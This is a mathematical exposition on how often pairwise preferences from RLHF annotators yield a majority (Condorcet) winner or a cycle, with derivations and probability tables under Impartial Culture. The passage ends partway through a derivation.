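# How often many annotators' pairwise preferences have a majority winner, and what this means for reward models

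## Pairwise comparisons, majority winners and cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single number, and then train the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. Annotators disagree, so the number has to represent the preferences of a group. The obvious way to define what a group prefers is majority rule, under which response A is better than response B if more than half of the annotators prefer it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that majority rule can produce a cycle when there are three or more options. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each person ranks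 the options consistently. In other cases one option beats all the rest. How often each happens depends on the number of options, the number of people and how much their tastes vary.

### How comparisons become a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

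The fitting step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. It depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

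The formula has no term for the annotator. If 73% of the labels favor A, the fitted scores are the same whether every annotator picks A about three times in four or 73% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. Real data probably contain some of both. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from language models that remember things about them, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. So some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individual annotators changing their answers.

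For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this pipeline famous, OpenAI had labelers rank several responses to a prompt at once. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that labelers now most commonly compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and that developers typically reduce the answer to a binary label before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that datasets may also contain rankings of more than two responses, but that pairs remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into choice models.

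The number of people who judge each pair is also small. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle sensitive information, has two reference responses per prompt and between two and six annotators for each, with a median of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more: four to eight responses per prompt and three annotators per pair. (This is advice, and it says little about what laboratories actually do.)

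Some projects collect no new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its scores from an existing open reward model, and the experiments in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) use a large language model as the judge. But Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, though people outside the companies don't know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest ones.

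### Majorities, winners and cycles

Here n is the number of responses to a prompt and m is the number of annotators. Voting theorists often use n for voters and m for candidates, so their formulas need n and m swapped.

A *ranking* is an order of all n responses from best to worst, without ties. The theory assumes that each annotator has one. There are n! possible rankings (6 for three responses, 24 for four, and more than 3.6 million for ten). Response A beats response B by *pairwise majority* if more than half of the annotators rank A above B. A *majority winner* is a response that beats every other response by pairwise majority. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, call it a Condorcet winner. A *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, is a chain of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

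Three annotators are enough to make a cycle. This happens if the first ranks the responses ABC (A best, C worst), the second BCA and the third CAB.

| Pair | First annotator (ABC) | Second annotator (BCA) | Third annotator (CAB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Whichever response a developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, explained that this happens because each majority has different members. The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. No annotator belongs to all three majorities, so the group's preferences can form a cycle even though each annotator's preferences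 are consistent.

Cleaning the data can hide such a cycle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. Every comparison in the table is a 2–1 split, which is 67% agreement, so this rule would delete them all.

Cycles can also arise without the symmetry of this example. Guilbaud gives a case with sixty voters, adapted from Condorcet, in which 23 rank the options ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. B beats C by 42 to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each margin is comfortable.

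A majority winner can be the first choice of fewer people than any other option. In another of Condorcet's examples, 23 voters rank the options ACB, 19 BCA, 16 CBA and 2 CAB. Only 18 of the 60 put C first, while 23 put A first and 19 put B first. Yet C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, because all the other voters put C second.

With only two responses, one is the majority winner unless the annotators split evenly. A majority cycle requires at least three responses, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain one, however much its annotators disagree.

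The question still matters for such datasets. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. In an election, every voter typically ranks the same short list of candidates, and the aim is to pick from that list. In RLHF, different annotators see different small samples from an unlimited supply of responses, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. The full rankings in the definitions above are thus an idealization, describing what annotators would say if asked about every pair. The language model in training can also produce far more than two candidates for any prompt.

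### A winner above a cycle

If no pair of responses is tied, the absence of a cycle implies that there is a majority winner, but the two conditions are not equivalent. We can prove the implication by starting at any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. Without a cycle, we never return to an earlier response, and since there are only n responses, we must eventually stop. We stop at a response that nothing beats, and since there are no ties, it beats every other response.

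The condition about ties matters more for annotation than for elections because annotator panels are small. If two annotators rank three responses ABC and BAC, A and B each beat C 2–0 but tie with each other, so there is neither a cycle nor a majority winner. Two annotators can never produce a cycle, because a majority requires both to agree and neither annotator's ranking contains a cycle. Ties can't occur when an odd number of annotators give strict rankings.

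The converse is not true. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses. Each entry is the share of annotators who prefer the response on the left to the one at the top.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y2 | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| y3 | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
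| y4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Majority preferences among the first three responses form a cycle: y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1. But y4 beats all three, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so it is the majority winner despite the cycle.

Three annotators with the rankings DABC, DBCA and CABD produce the same pattern. A, B and C form the cycle from the earlier example, while D beats each of them 2–1, even though the third annotator ranks D last.

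With three responses and no ties, there is a majority winner exactly when there is no cycle. Any cycle has to include all three responses, so each of them loses to another and none can be the winner. With four or more responses, one can beat all the others even if some of those others form a cycle, so the chance of a majority winner is at least as large as the chance of no cycle, and often larger. A majority winner is enough for someone who only wants the best response, but scores can agree with the majority on every pair only if there are no cycles, because each score in a cycle would have to be larger than the next, which is impossible.

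Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, any set of responses with a cycle also contains a cycle of three. For example, in a cycle of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether a set of responses contains a cycle.

### Cultures and Impartial Culture

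To calculate how often majority winners or cycles occur, we need an assumption about where the annotators' rankings come from. Social choice theorists call such an assumption a *culture*, a probability distribution over rankings from which each annotator's ranking is drawn at random. A culture that puts 90% of the probability on ABC describes annotators who nearly all agree, and one that puts half on ABC and half on CBA describes two opposed camps.

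Under *Impartial Culture* (IC), all n! rankings are equally likely and each annotator draws one independently. With three responses, each ranking has probability 1/6. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) traces the model to Guilbaud and describes it as apparently both the oldest and the most widely used model for simulating votes. Guilbaud wanted to know whether cycles were exceptional, but thought historical examples were too scattered to give a frequency. He therefore listed every combination of rankings, counted each once, and calculated the proportion with a cycle, which is 12 out of 216 for three voters and three options. Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* points out that English-language writers mainly quoted Guilbaud's paper for its formula for very large electorates, which he gave with almost no explanation of how to derive it.

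IC is an implausible model of how people compare AI responses. It assumes an annotator is equally likely to prefer either response in any pair, even when one is correct and the other is garbled. In Bradley–Terry terms, all responses have the same score. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) calls the model "highly unrealistic", yet in its survey of conference papers from 2010 to 2023, 16.2% of those with experiments on ranked ballots used only IC. Researchers still use IC because it has no parameters to choose and treats all responses alike, which makes exact results possible and provides a baseline for other models. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) uses it as a theoretical baseline alongside a large collection of real elections.

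People sometimes call IC the worst case, meaning that any realistic group should have fewer cycles. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, support this with a theorem. They proved that with three options, as the number of voters grows without limit, no culture produces more cycles than IC unless the culture's own majority preferences already form a cycle. They conjectured the same for any number of options.

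The result depends on taking the limit of many voters, and annotator panels are far too small to approximate it. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a culture in which slightly more than half of the probability lies on ABC and the rest is split equally between BCA and CAB. The majority preferences in this culture are consistent and A wins, though it only barely beats C. But three annotators drawn from it produce a cycle if each holds a different ranking. This can happen in six orders, so the probability of a cycle is about 6 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or 19%. Under IC, the probability for three annotators is less than 6%.

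## Few responses and many annotators under Impartial Culture

Under Impartial Culture (IC), three annotators who rank three responses produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, so there is a majority winner 94.4% of the time. Larger panels with an odd number of annotators have a majority winner slightly less often, and the probability levels off at 91.2% as the panel grows. Guilbaud published this limit in 1952, as an 8.77% chance of a cycle. The limit follows from a single correlation, which also explains what happens with more responses or when different people judge different pairs.

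### Three responses

Suppose one annotator ranks A, B and C at random. Let X be +1 if they rank A above B and −1 otherwise, and let Y be the same for A and C. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Both are +1 if the annotator puts A first, and both are −1 if they put A last. X and Y differ only when A is in the middle, which happens a third of the time. The product XY is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, so its average is 1/3. Since X and Y both have mean 0 and variance 1, this average is their correlation. An annotator who prefers A to B also prefers A to C with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the two preferences were independent.

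Summing X over all m annotators gives A's margin over B, which is the number of annotators who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Summing Y gives A's margin over C, and A is the majority winner if both margins are positive. By the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of the two margins approaches a bivariate normal as m grows, and their correlation stays at 1/3. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove this in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* for odd and even panels and for any culture with independent annotators. Earlier papers had used the approximation without a full proof.

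The probability that two such normal variables are both positive has a simple geometric form. We can picture them as the position of a random point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, measured along two axes. If the correlation is ρ, the angle between the axes is the one whose cosine is ρ. Each variable is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and both are positive inside a wedge whose angle is 180° minus the angle between the axes. For ρ = 1/3 the axes are 70.5° apart, so the wedge covers 109.5°, or 30.4% of the full circle. In general,

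$$P(\text{both positive}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

B and C have the same chance of winning as A, and at most one response can win, so we can add the three probabilities:

$$3\left[\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\right] = 3 \times 0.3041 = 0.9123$$

(This assumes independent annotators. Under the Impartial Anonymous Culture, which makes every tally of rankings equally likely and so makes annotators correlated, the limit is 15/16.)

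Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, calculates that when a large panel compares three responses, each of the six consistent orders has a probability of 15.2% and each of the two cycles has a probability of 4.4%. If the three pairwise contests were uncorrelated, all eight outcomes would be equally likely, and the probability of a majority winner would be 3/4.

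Cycles are rarer than they would be if each annotator judged the three pairs independently, because no annotator holds a cyclic ranking. Every ranking agrees with either one or two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". Each annotator therefore adds +1 or −1 to the sum of the three margins around the cycle, whereas three independent judgments could also add +3 or −3. With m annotators, the variance of the sum is m instead of 3m. A cycle in this direction requires all three margins to be positive, which is less likely when their sum tends to be closer to zero.

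Harrison-Trainor extends this to any number of responses, n, by splitting the margins into a cyclic component and a component that reflects some responses doing better than others overall. Per annotator, the variance is 1/3 in any direction of the cyclic component and (n + 1)/3 in any direction of the second, so random panels tend towards consistent orders. Harrison-Trainor also conjectures that patterns of majorities closer to a ranking are always more probable than those further from one, and verifies this for up to five responses.

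### From four to ten responses

With four responses, A has to beat three rivals. Under IC, A is as likely to beat all three as to lose to all three, because reversing every annotator's ranking turns one outcome into the other. This symmetry lets us calculate the probability that A beats all three from the case of two rivals.

Let p₂ be the probability that A beats two given rivals (0.3041 in a large panel) and p₃ the probability that it beats three. A loses to all three with probability p₃, so it beats at least one of them with probability 1 − p₃. By inclusion–exclusion, the same probability is 3/2 − 3p₂ + p₃, because A beats each single rival half the time. Setting the two equal gives p₃ = (3p₂ − 1/2)/2 = 0.2061. There are four possible winners, so the probability that one exists is

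$$4\left[\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3\arcsin(1/3)}{4\pi}\right] = 0.8245$$

This is twice the figure for three responses, minus one. The relation holds for every odd number of annotators, because the argument used only the symmetry of IC and the absence of ties. With three annotators, the probability is 17/18 for three responses and 8/9 for four.

The same trick works whenever n is even, but it needs the figures for smaller n. Unlike the formulas for fewer responses, those that Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari list for five, six and seven responses contain integrals that have to be evaluated numerically. It is easier to use a single integral that covers every n. Pittel (2025) derives it in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, using a method that also gives exact answers for small panels.

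Suppose each annotator gives every response an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the responses from highest number to lowest. All rankings are then equally likely, as IC requires. If annotator i gives A the number uᵢ, that annotator prefers A to a given rival with probability uᵢ, the chance that the rival's number is lower. Once A's numbers u = (u₁, …, uₘ) are fixed, its contests against different rivals are independent, because each rival has its own numbers. If A beats a given rival with probability f(u), it beats all n − 1 rivals with probability f(u)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging this over A's numbers and multiplying by n gives the exact probability of a majority winner.

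For three annotators,

$$f(u) = u_1u_2 + u_1u_3 + u_2u_3 - 2u_1u_2u_3$$

because A needs at least two of the three votes. With three responses, the average of f² is 17/54, and multiplying by three gives the familiar 17/18.

For a large panel, we only need to know how lucky A was overall. Its expected number of votes against any rival is the sum of the uᵢ, which varies around m/2 with variance m/12. The rival's numbers add further randomness, with a variance of about m/6. Let y be A's luck, measured in standard deviations of the randomness that comes from the rival. Then y is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance (1/12)/(1/6) = 1/2, so its density is e^(−y²)/√π. Given y, A beats each rival with probability Φ(y), the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. The probability of a majority winner is therefore

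$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(y)^{n-1}\,\frac{e^{-y^2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,dy$$

The statement of Pittel's theorem misprints the exponential, so the version here comes from the proof. As a check, for n = 2 the average of Φ(y) is 1/2 by symmetry, so the result is 1, which is correct for two responses without ties. The correlation of 1/3 also remains, because how highly the annotators happen to rate A affects all of its contests. This shared effect contributes m/12 of the m/4 variance in A's votes against any one rival.

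| Responses (n) | Three annotators | Limit for many annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9444 | 0.9123 |
| 4 | 0.8889 | 0.8245 |
| 5 | 0.8400 | 0.7487 |
| 6 | 0.7978 | 0.6848 |
| 7 | 0.7612 | 0.6308 |
| 8 | 0.7293 | 0.5849 |
| 9 | 0.7011 | 0.5455 |
| 10 | 0.6760 | 0.5113 |

Harrison-Trainor compiled most of these values from earlier work. The entries for three annotators with nine and ten responses were calculated from Pittel's exact formula.

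With ten responses, a large panel has a majority winner about half the time. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that, in the limit of many annotators, each additional response lowers the probability of a majority winner, which approaches zero as the number of responses grows. Panel size also matters more when there are more responses. Going from three annotators to a very large panel lowers the probability by three percentage points with three responses and by more than sixteen with ten.

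### Odd and even panels

In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) show that the number of annotators needed for the limit to be a good approximation depends on whether that number is odd or even. For a fixed number of responses and an odd number of annotators m, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. When m is even, there is an additional negative term that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

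The values for odd panels fit this well. With three responses, the probability is 0.9306 for five annotators, 0.9250 for seven and 0.9180 for fifteen. The gap to the limit is about 0.09/m for m annotators, so nine annotators bring it within one percentage point. With eight responses, the gap is about 0.4/m, so the same precision takes about forty annotators.

Panels with an even number of annotators behave very differently when they are small, because contests can end in ties. With two annotators, one response beats another only if both annotators prefer it, so a majority winner exists only if both rank the same response first. The chance of that is 1/n for n responses, which is 33% for three responses and 10% for ten. PrivacyAlign is close to this case, with a median of two annotators.

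For four annotators and three responses we can also do the calculation by hand. A has to get at least three of the four votes against both B and C. An annotator prefers A to both with probability 1/3, to B only with probability 1/6, to C only with probability 1/6, and to neither with probability 1/3. A wins in the following cases:

- All four annotators prefer A to both rivals, which has a probability of 1/81.
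- Exactly three of them do, and it does not matter what the fourth thinks. This has a probability of 8/81.
- Two of them do, one prefers A only to B, and one prefers A only to C. This has a probability of 3/81.

The total is 12/81, and multiplying by three possible winners gives 4/9. So adding a fourth annotator reduces the chance of a majority winner from 94% to 44%. A drop also occurs outside IC. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari calculate the lowest probability of a majority winner that any culture with independent annotators can produce for three responses, and it falls from 78% with three annotators to 33% with four.

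The effect of ties shrinks slowly as panels grow. The probability that a given pair ties is about 0.8/√m, or 8% with 100 annotators. Margins are odd numbers in an odd panel, so the cutoff for a win is 0, halfway between −1 and +1, while in an even panel they are even numbers and the cutoff is 1, halfway between a tie at 0 and a win at 2. In standard units, the cutoff is 1/√m higher for an even panel. For each response, this removes the outcomes in which it narrowly wins one contest and also wins the other. Either of its two contests could be the narrow one, and each case removes a probability of about (0.4/√m) × 1/2, where 0.4 is the height of the normal curve at zero. Over three responses, the loss is 1.2/√m. By this calculation, a panel of 100 annotators has a majority winner about 79% of the time, compared with 91% for a panel of 99 or 101.

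When an even panel has no majority winner, the cause is thus often just a tie, which is a milder problem than a cycle. With two annotators, each one's favorite response wins or ties every comparison, so at least one response is always undefeated. A tie-breaking rule or one more annotator would settle these cases, but not a cycle with large margins.

### When different people judge each pair

The calculations so far assume that every annotator ranks every response. In RLHF, different annotators often see different responses, as Dai and Fleisig point out, so the people who compare A with B may not be the people who compare A with C. If the panels don't overlap at all, A's margins over B and C are independent and their correlation is 0. With an odd number of labels per pair, each contest is a fair coin toss. A beats all n − 1 rivals with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and the probability that some response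 does so is

$$\frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

This gives 0.75 for three responses, 0.50 for four and 0.31 for five. For ten responses it gives only 0.02, compared with 0.51 when a large panel ranks all of them. The formula does not assume a large number of annotators, so it also applies to a dataset with a single label per pair.

Collecting comparisons this way can therefore create cycles that are not in any group's majority preferences. In the three-annotator example from the previous section, a single group of people had cyclic majority preferences. With separate panels, the group that prefers A to B may never have seen C. The theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues also no longer applies, because it assumes that the same people rank all three options. Under that assumption, a very large panel produces a cycle at most 8.8% of the time, unless the population's own majority preferences are cyclic. When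 separate panels are drawn from a population that is evenly split on every pair, a quarter of the results are cycles.

Partial overlap falls between the two cases. Suppose that half of the labels for each pair come from people who also judged a given other pair. (With three responses, this happens if each annotator judges two of the three pairs and all combinations are equally common.) Only the shared annotators contribute to the covariance of A's two margins, so the covariance is (m/2) × 1/3, where m is now the number of labels per pair. The variance of each margin is still m. The correlation is then 1/6, and the probability of a majority winner is

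$$3\left[\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/6)}{2\pi}\right] = 0.83$$

Inconsistent annotators have a similar effect, even if each of them judges every pair. In the study of memory in language models described earlier, participants repeated their choices 68% of the time. Suppose each annotator has a stable ranking but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. Two answers about the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68 and e = 0.2. Such errors multiply the covariance between labels for different pairs by (1 − 2e)² = 0.36. The correlation drops from 0.33 to 0.12, and the probability of a majority winner among three responses drops from 0.91 to 0.81. This calculation is rough because the study was small and real errors are probably not independent.

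Reducing groups of labels to one label before counting them also weakens the correlation. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) considers a two-level vote in which each group of three voters settles each pair by majority, and a second majority vote is then taken across the groups. For three options and many voters, this raises the chance of a cycle from 8.8% to 12.5%. The formulas above give the same result. A group of three prefers A to both B and C with probability 17/54, so the correlation between the group's two decisions is 4 × 17/54 − 1 = 7/27, which is less than 1/3. Putting 7/27 into the arcsine formula gives a majority winner 87.5% of the time. A developer who stores only the majority label from each trio of annotators makes the same reduction. According to results cited in the paper, simple majority gives the highest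 chance of a winner in large electorates among rules in which no single voter has much influence.

### How large the majorities are

Under IC, every pair of responses is exactly tied in the population, so the population has no majority winner. With three responses, a large odd panel drawn from it still has one 91% of the time. Which response wins depends on the chance selection of annotators, so if a second panel also had a winner, it would be the same response only a third of the time.

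Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman discuss this difference between a sample and its population in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*. Researchers usually judge a voting procedure by whether it picks the majority winner of the random sample it is applied to. These three authors instead ask how often the result in a sample matches the population's majority preferences. That question is more relevant to training a reward model, because the annotators stand in for a larger group of users. Under IC the question has no good answer, because the population has no majority preferences to match.

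The accidental majorities are also small. Each annotator's choice between A and B is a fair coin toss, so the share of the panel that prefers A varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). That is 16 percentage points for ten annotators, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. A typical majority in a panel of 1,000 is therefore about 516 to 484. In the Bradley–Terry model, this split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.06, compared with 1 for a 73% majority.

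Cycles in large panels have margins like these. As we saw, each annotator adds +1 or −1 to the sum of the three margins around a cycle. For 1,000 annotators, this sum has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32 votes, and is more than three standard deviations from zero only 0.27% of the time. Cycles occur 8.8% of the time, so at most about 3% of them can have a sum that large. In the rest, the three margins total less than 95 votes, so the smallest is under 32 votes, which is a majority of less than 51.6%.

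By comparison, in the cycle among sixty voters that Guilbaud adapted from Condorcet, fifty voters have rankings that agree with two of the three majorities, and ten have rankings that agree with only one. Under IC a voter is equally likely to be of either kind, so getting at least fifty of the first kind is as likely as getting at least 50 heads in 60 coin tosses, which has a chance of less than one in ten million. If annotators who all judged the same pairs produced a cycle like that, we could be confident that it reflected something about their tastes rather than chance.

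Under IC, cycles still occur however large the panel is. Harrison-Trainor proves that every possible pattern of majorities keeps a positive probability as the panel grows, because the margins and the differences between them grow at the same rate, √m. This requires the population to be exactly evenly split on each pair. If 55% preferred A to B, the expected margin would grow in proportion to m, and with 1,000 annotators A's expected lead over an even split would be about three standard deviations.

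Cycles are more common among panels in which every contest is very close. Hązła and colleagues prove that under IC, if no margin exceeds d votes and d is small compared with √m, every pattern of majorities is about equally likely in a large odd panel. The probability of a majority winner is then n/2ⁿ⁻¹, the same as with separate annotators for each pair, and the probability of no cycles at all is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For four responses these are 50% and 37.5%, so in one close panel in eight, one response beats the other three and those three form a cycle. The result still holds if one of the contests is not close.

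When all the contests are close, the correlation between them disappears, even though the same annotators judge every contest. The correlation makes A likely to do well against both rivals or badly against both, by margins of the order of √m. But within a few votes of zero, the normal distribution is almost flat, so a narrow win over B is about as likely to come with a narrow loss to C as with a narrow win. In a panel of 1,001, where a typical margin is 32 votes, a close contest might have a margin of one or three. Under IC, it becomes very rare for all the contests to be that close as the panel grows, though Hązła and colleagues suggest that close contests may be more common in practice than the model implies.

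## Many responses under Impartial Culture

With ten responses, a large panel has a majority winner about half the time, but a language model can produce far more than ten responses to a prompt. Under Impartial Culture (IC), the probability of a majority winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. The decline is slow with three annotators, who have a majority winner among 100 responses about 26% of the time and among 10,000 about 3% of the time. Cycles among some of the responses become common with far fewer responses. Three annotators who rank six responses produce at least one cycle about half the time.

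### From a conjecture to an exact rate

In 1968 Garman and Kamien calculated the probability of a majority winner for small numbers of voters and options. They conjectured that it tends to zero as the number of options grows and the number of voters stays fixed. Robert May proved this in 1971. He also found how fast the probability falls for three voters, but for larger groups he showed only that it falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of options. The true rate for five or more voters was unknown until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, determined it for every odd number of voters.

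Let the number of annotators be m = 2k − 1, so that k of them make a majority. Sauermann proves that for a fixed k and a large number of responses n,

$$P(\text{majority winner}) \approx C_k\, n^{-(k-1)/k}$$

where C_k is a constant that depends only on k. The error is at most of order (ln n)^(1/k)/n. The exponent is 1/2 for three annotators, 2/3 for five and 3/4 for seven, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Ten times as many responses therefore divide the probability by about 3.2 for three annotators, 4.6 for five and 5.6 for seven.

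The proof starts from the random numbers that Pittel later borrowed for the integral in the previous section, but here each annotator prefers responses with lower numbers. If response A's numbers are x₁, …, x_m, then xᵢ is the probability that annotator i prefers a given rival to A.

Let Q be the probability, given A's numbers, that a given rival beats A, which takes at least k annotators. The exact formula from the previous section then becomes

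$$P(\text{majority winner}) = n\int_{[0,1]^m} (1-Q(x))^{n-1}\,dx$$

When n is large, A has almost no chance of winning unless Q is very small. Sauermann therefore sets aside the cases where Q is larger than 2 ln n/(n − 1). In these cases (1 − Q)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1/n², and together they add at most 1/n to the result.

In the remaining cases, Q is approximately σ_k(x), the sum of the products of the k numbers for each group of k annotators. Each product is the probability that all k annotators in that group prefer the rival. The sum is slightly larger than Q because it counts a rival more than once if more than k annotators prefer it, but this hardly matters when Q is small.

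So for A to win, σ_k(x) must be about 1/n or less. Each term in σ_k is a product of k numbers, so this happens when all of A's numbers are at most around n^(−1/k). The probability that all 2k − 1 of them are that small is about n^(−(2k−1)/k). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so we multiply by n and get n^(−(k−1)/k), as in the theorem.

For example, with three annotators and 10,000 responses, a response has to be in roughly the top 1% of every annotator's ranking. A given response has a one-in-a-million chance of that, and there are 10,000 responses, so the probability of a winner is of the order of 1%. The constant replaces this rough cutoff with an exact calculation, since a response can also win with one weaker placing and two stronger ones. Sauermann gives it as

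$$C_k = \int_0^\infty\!\!\cdots\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma_k(x_1,\dots,x_{2k-1})}\,dx_1\cdots dx_{2k-1}$$

For three annotators we can calculate it by hand. Here σ₂ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, and integrating over x₃ leaves e^(−x₁x₂)/(x₁ + x₂). Substituting x₁ = st and x₂ = s(1 − t) gives

$$C_2 = \int_0^1\!\int_0^\infty e^{-s^2t(1-t)}\,ds\,dt = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\int_0^1\frac{dt}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}} = \frac{\pi^{3/2}}{2} \approx 2.784$$

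With three annotators and n responses, the probability of a majority winner is approximately 2.78/√n, or 0.28 for 100 responses and 0.028 for 10,000. Sauermann's paper labels the constant 2.78 as C₃, but three annotators correspond to k = 2.

### Small numbers of responses

The formula is inaccurate for the numbers of responses annotators usually compare. For three responses it gives a "probability" of 1.61, and the value falls below 1 only when there are eight or more.

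The main part of the error is easy to calculate. The integral for C₂ lets A's numbers run to infinity, but they really stop at 1. If x₃ is larger than 1, integrating over the other two numbers gives approximately 1/(nx₃)², so the excess is

$$n\int_1^\infty \frac{dx_3}{(n x_3)^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The same happens for each annotator, so the formula is too high by 3/n. Working in the other direction, the exact Q for three annotators is σ₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃. Leaving out the last term makes rivals look slightly stronger than they are, which lowers the result by 1/n. The net correction is −2/n:

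$$P(\text{majority winner}) \approx \frac{2.784}{\sqrt n} - \frac{2}{n}$$

The exact values in the table are those for three annotators from the previous section.

| Responses (n) | 2.784/√n | 2.784/√n − 2/n | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.607 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 1.245 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.734 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.680 | 0.676 |

With the correction, the formula is accurate to within about half a percentage point even for three responses. The correction lowers the result for 100 responses from 28% to 26%, and no longer matters for 10,000. The probability of a majority winner falls to one half at about 22 responses, to 10% at about 735, and to 1% at about 77,000.

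Even panels behave differently here too. With four annotators, A needs three votes against each rival, so a rival spoils A's chances by getting just two. The same argument applies with σ₂ taken over four numbers instead of three. All four have to be around 1/√n, which has a probability of about 1/n², and multiplying by n responses gives a rate of 1/n. The constant reduces to a single integral:

$$-\int_0^1 \frac{\ln v}{1-v+v^2}\,dv \approx 1.17$$

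By this calculation, four annotators have a majority winner among 100 responses only slightly more than 1% of the time, compared with 26% for three. As before, most of the difference comes from ties. Liu and colleagues prove that the rate is 1/n for every even panel of four or more, up to logarithmic factors. (Their theorem also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others.)

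### Many responses and many annotators

Sauermann's theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows, and the integral in the previous section keeps the number of responses fixed while the number of annotators grows. If both grow, neither result obviously applies. The integral relies on a normal approximation to the votes for each rival. A winner among n responses typically has only about a 1/n chance of losing to any given rival, and small errors in the approximation matter a great deal for probabilities this small.

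Pittel proves that the integral remains valid if m is much larger than n⁴. The error from the normal approximation is of order 1/√m for a single contest. It can grow to n/√m over all of one response's contests, and to n²/√m when we add the errors for all n possible winners. This total is small only if m is much larger than n⁴.

This condition requires far more than 10,000 annotators for ten responses, and far more than 100 million for 100 responses. The integral seems to be accurate with many fewer. For seven responses, n⁴ is 2,401, but in the values Harrison-Trainor compiled, fifteen annotators have a majority winner 65.4% of the time, compared with a limit of 63.1%. Pittel leaves open whether the condition can be relaxed.

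He also shows that the integral falls at least as fast as √(ln n) · ln ln n/n. We can calculate its leading behavior more precisely by changing variables from A's luck y to q, the probability that a given rival beats A. The integral becomes

$$2\sqrt{\pi}\,n\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n-1}\,\varphi(y)\,dq$$

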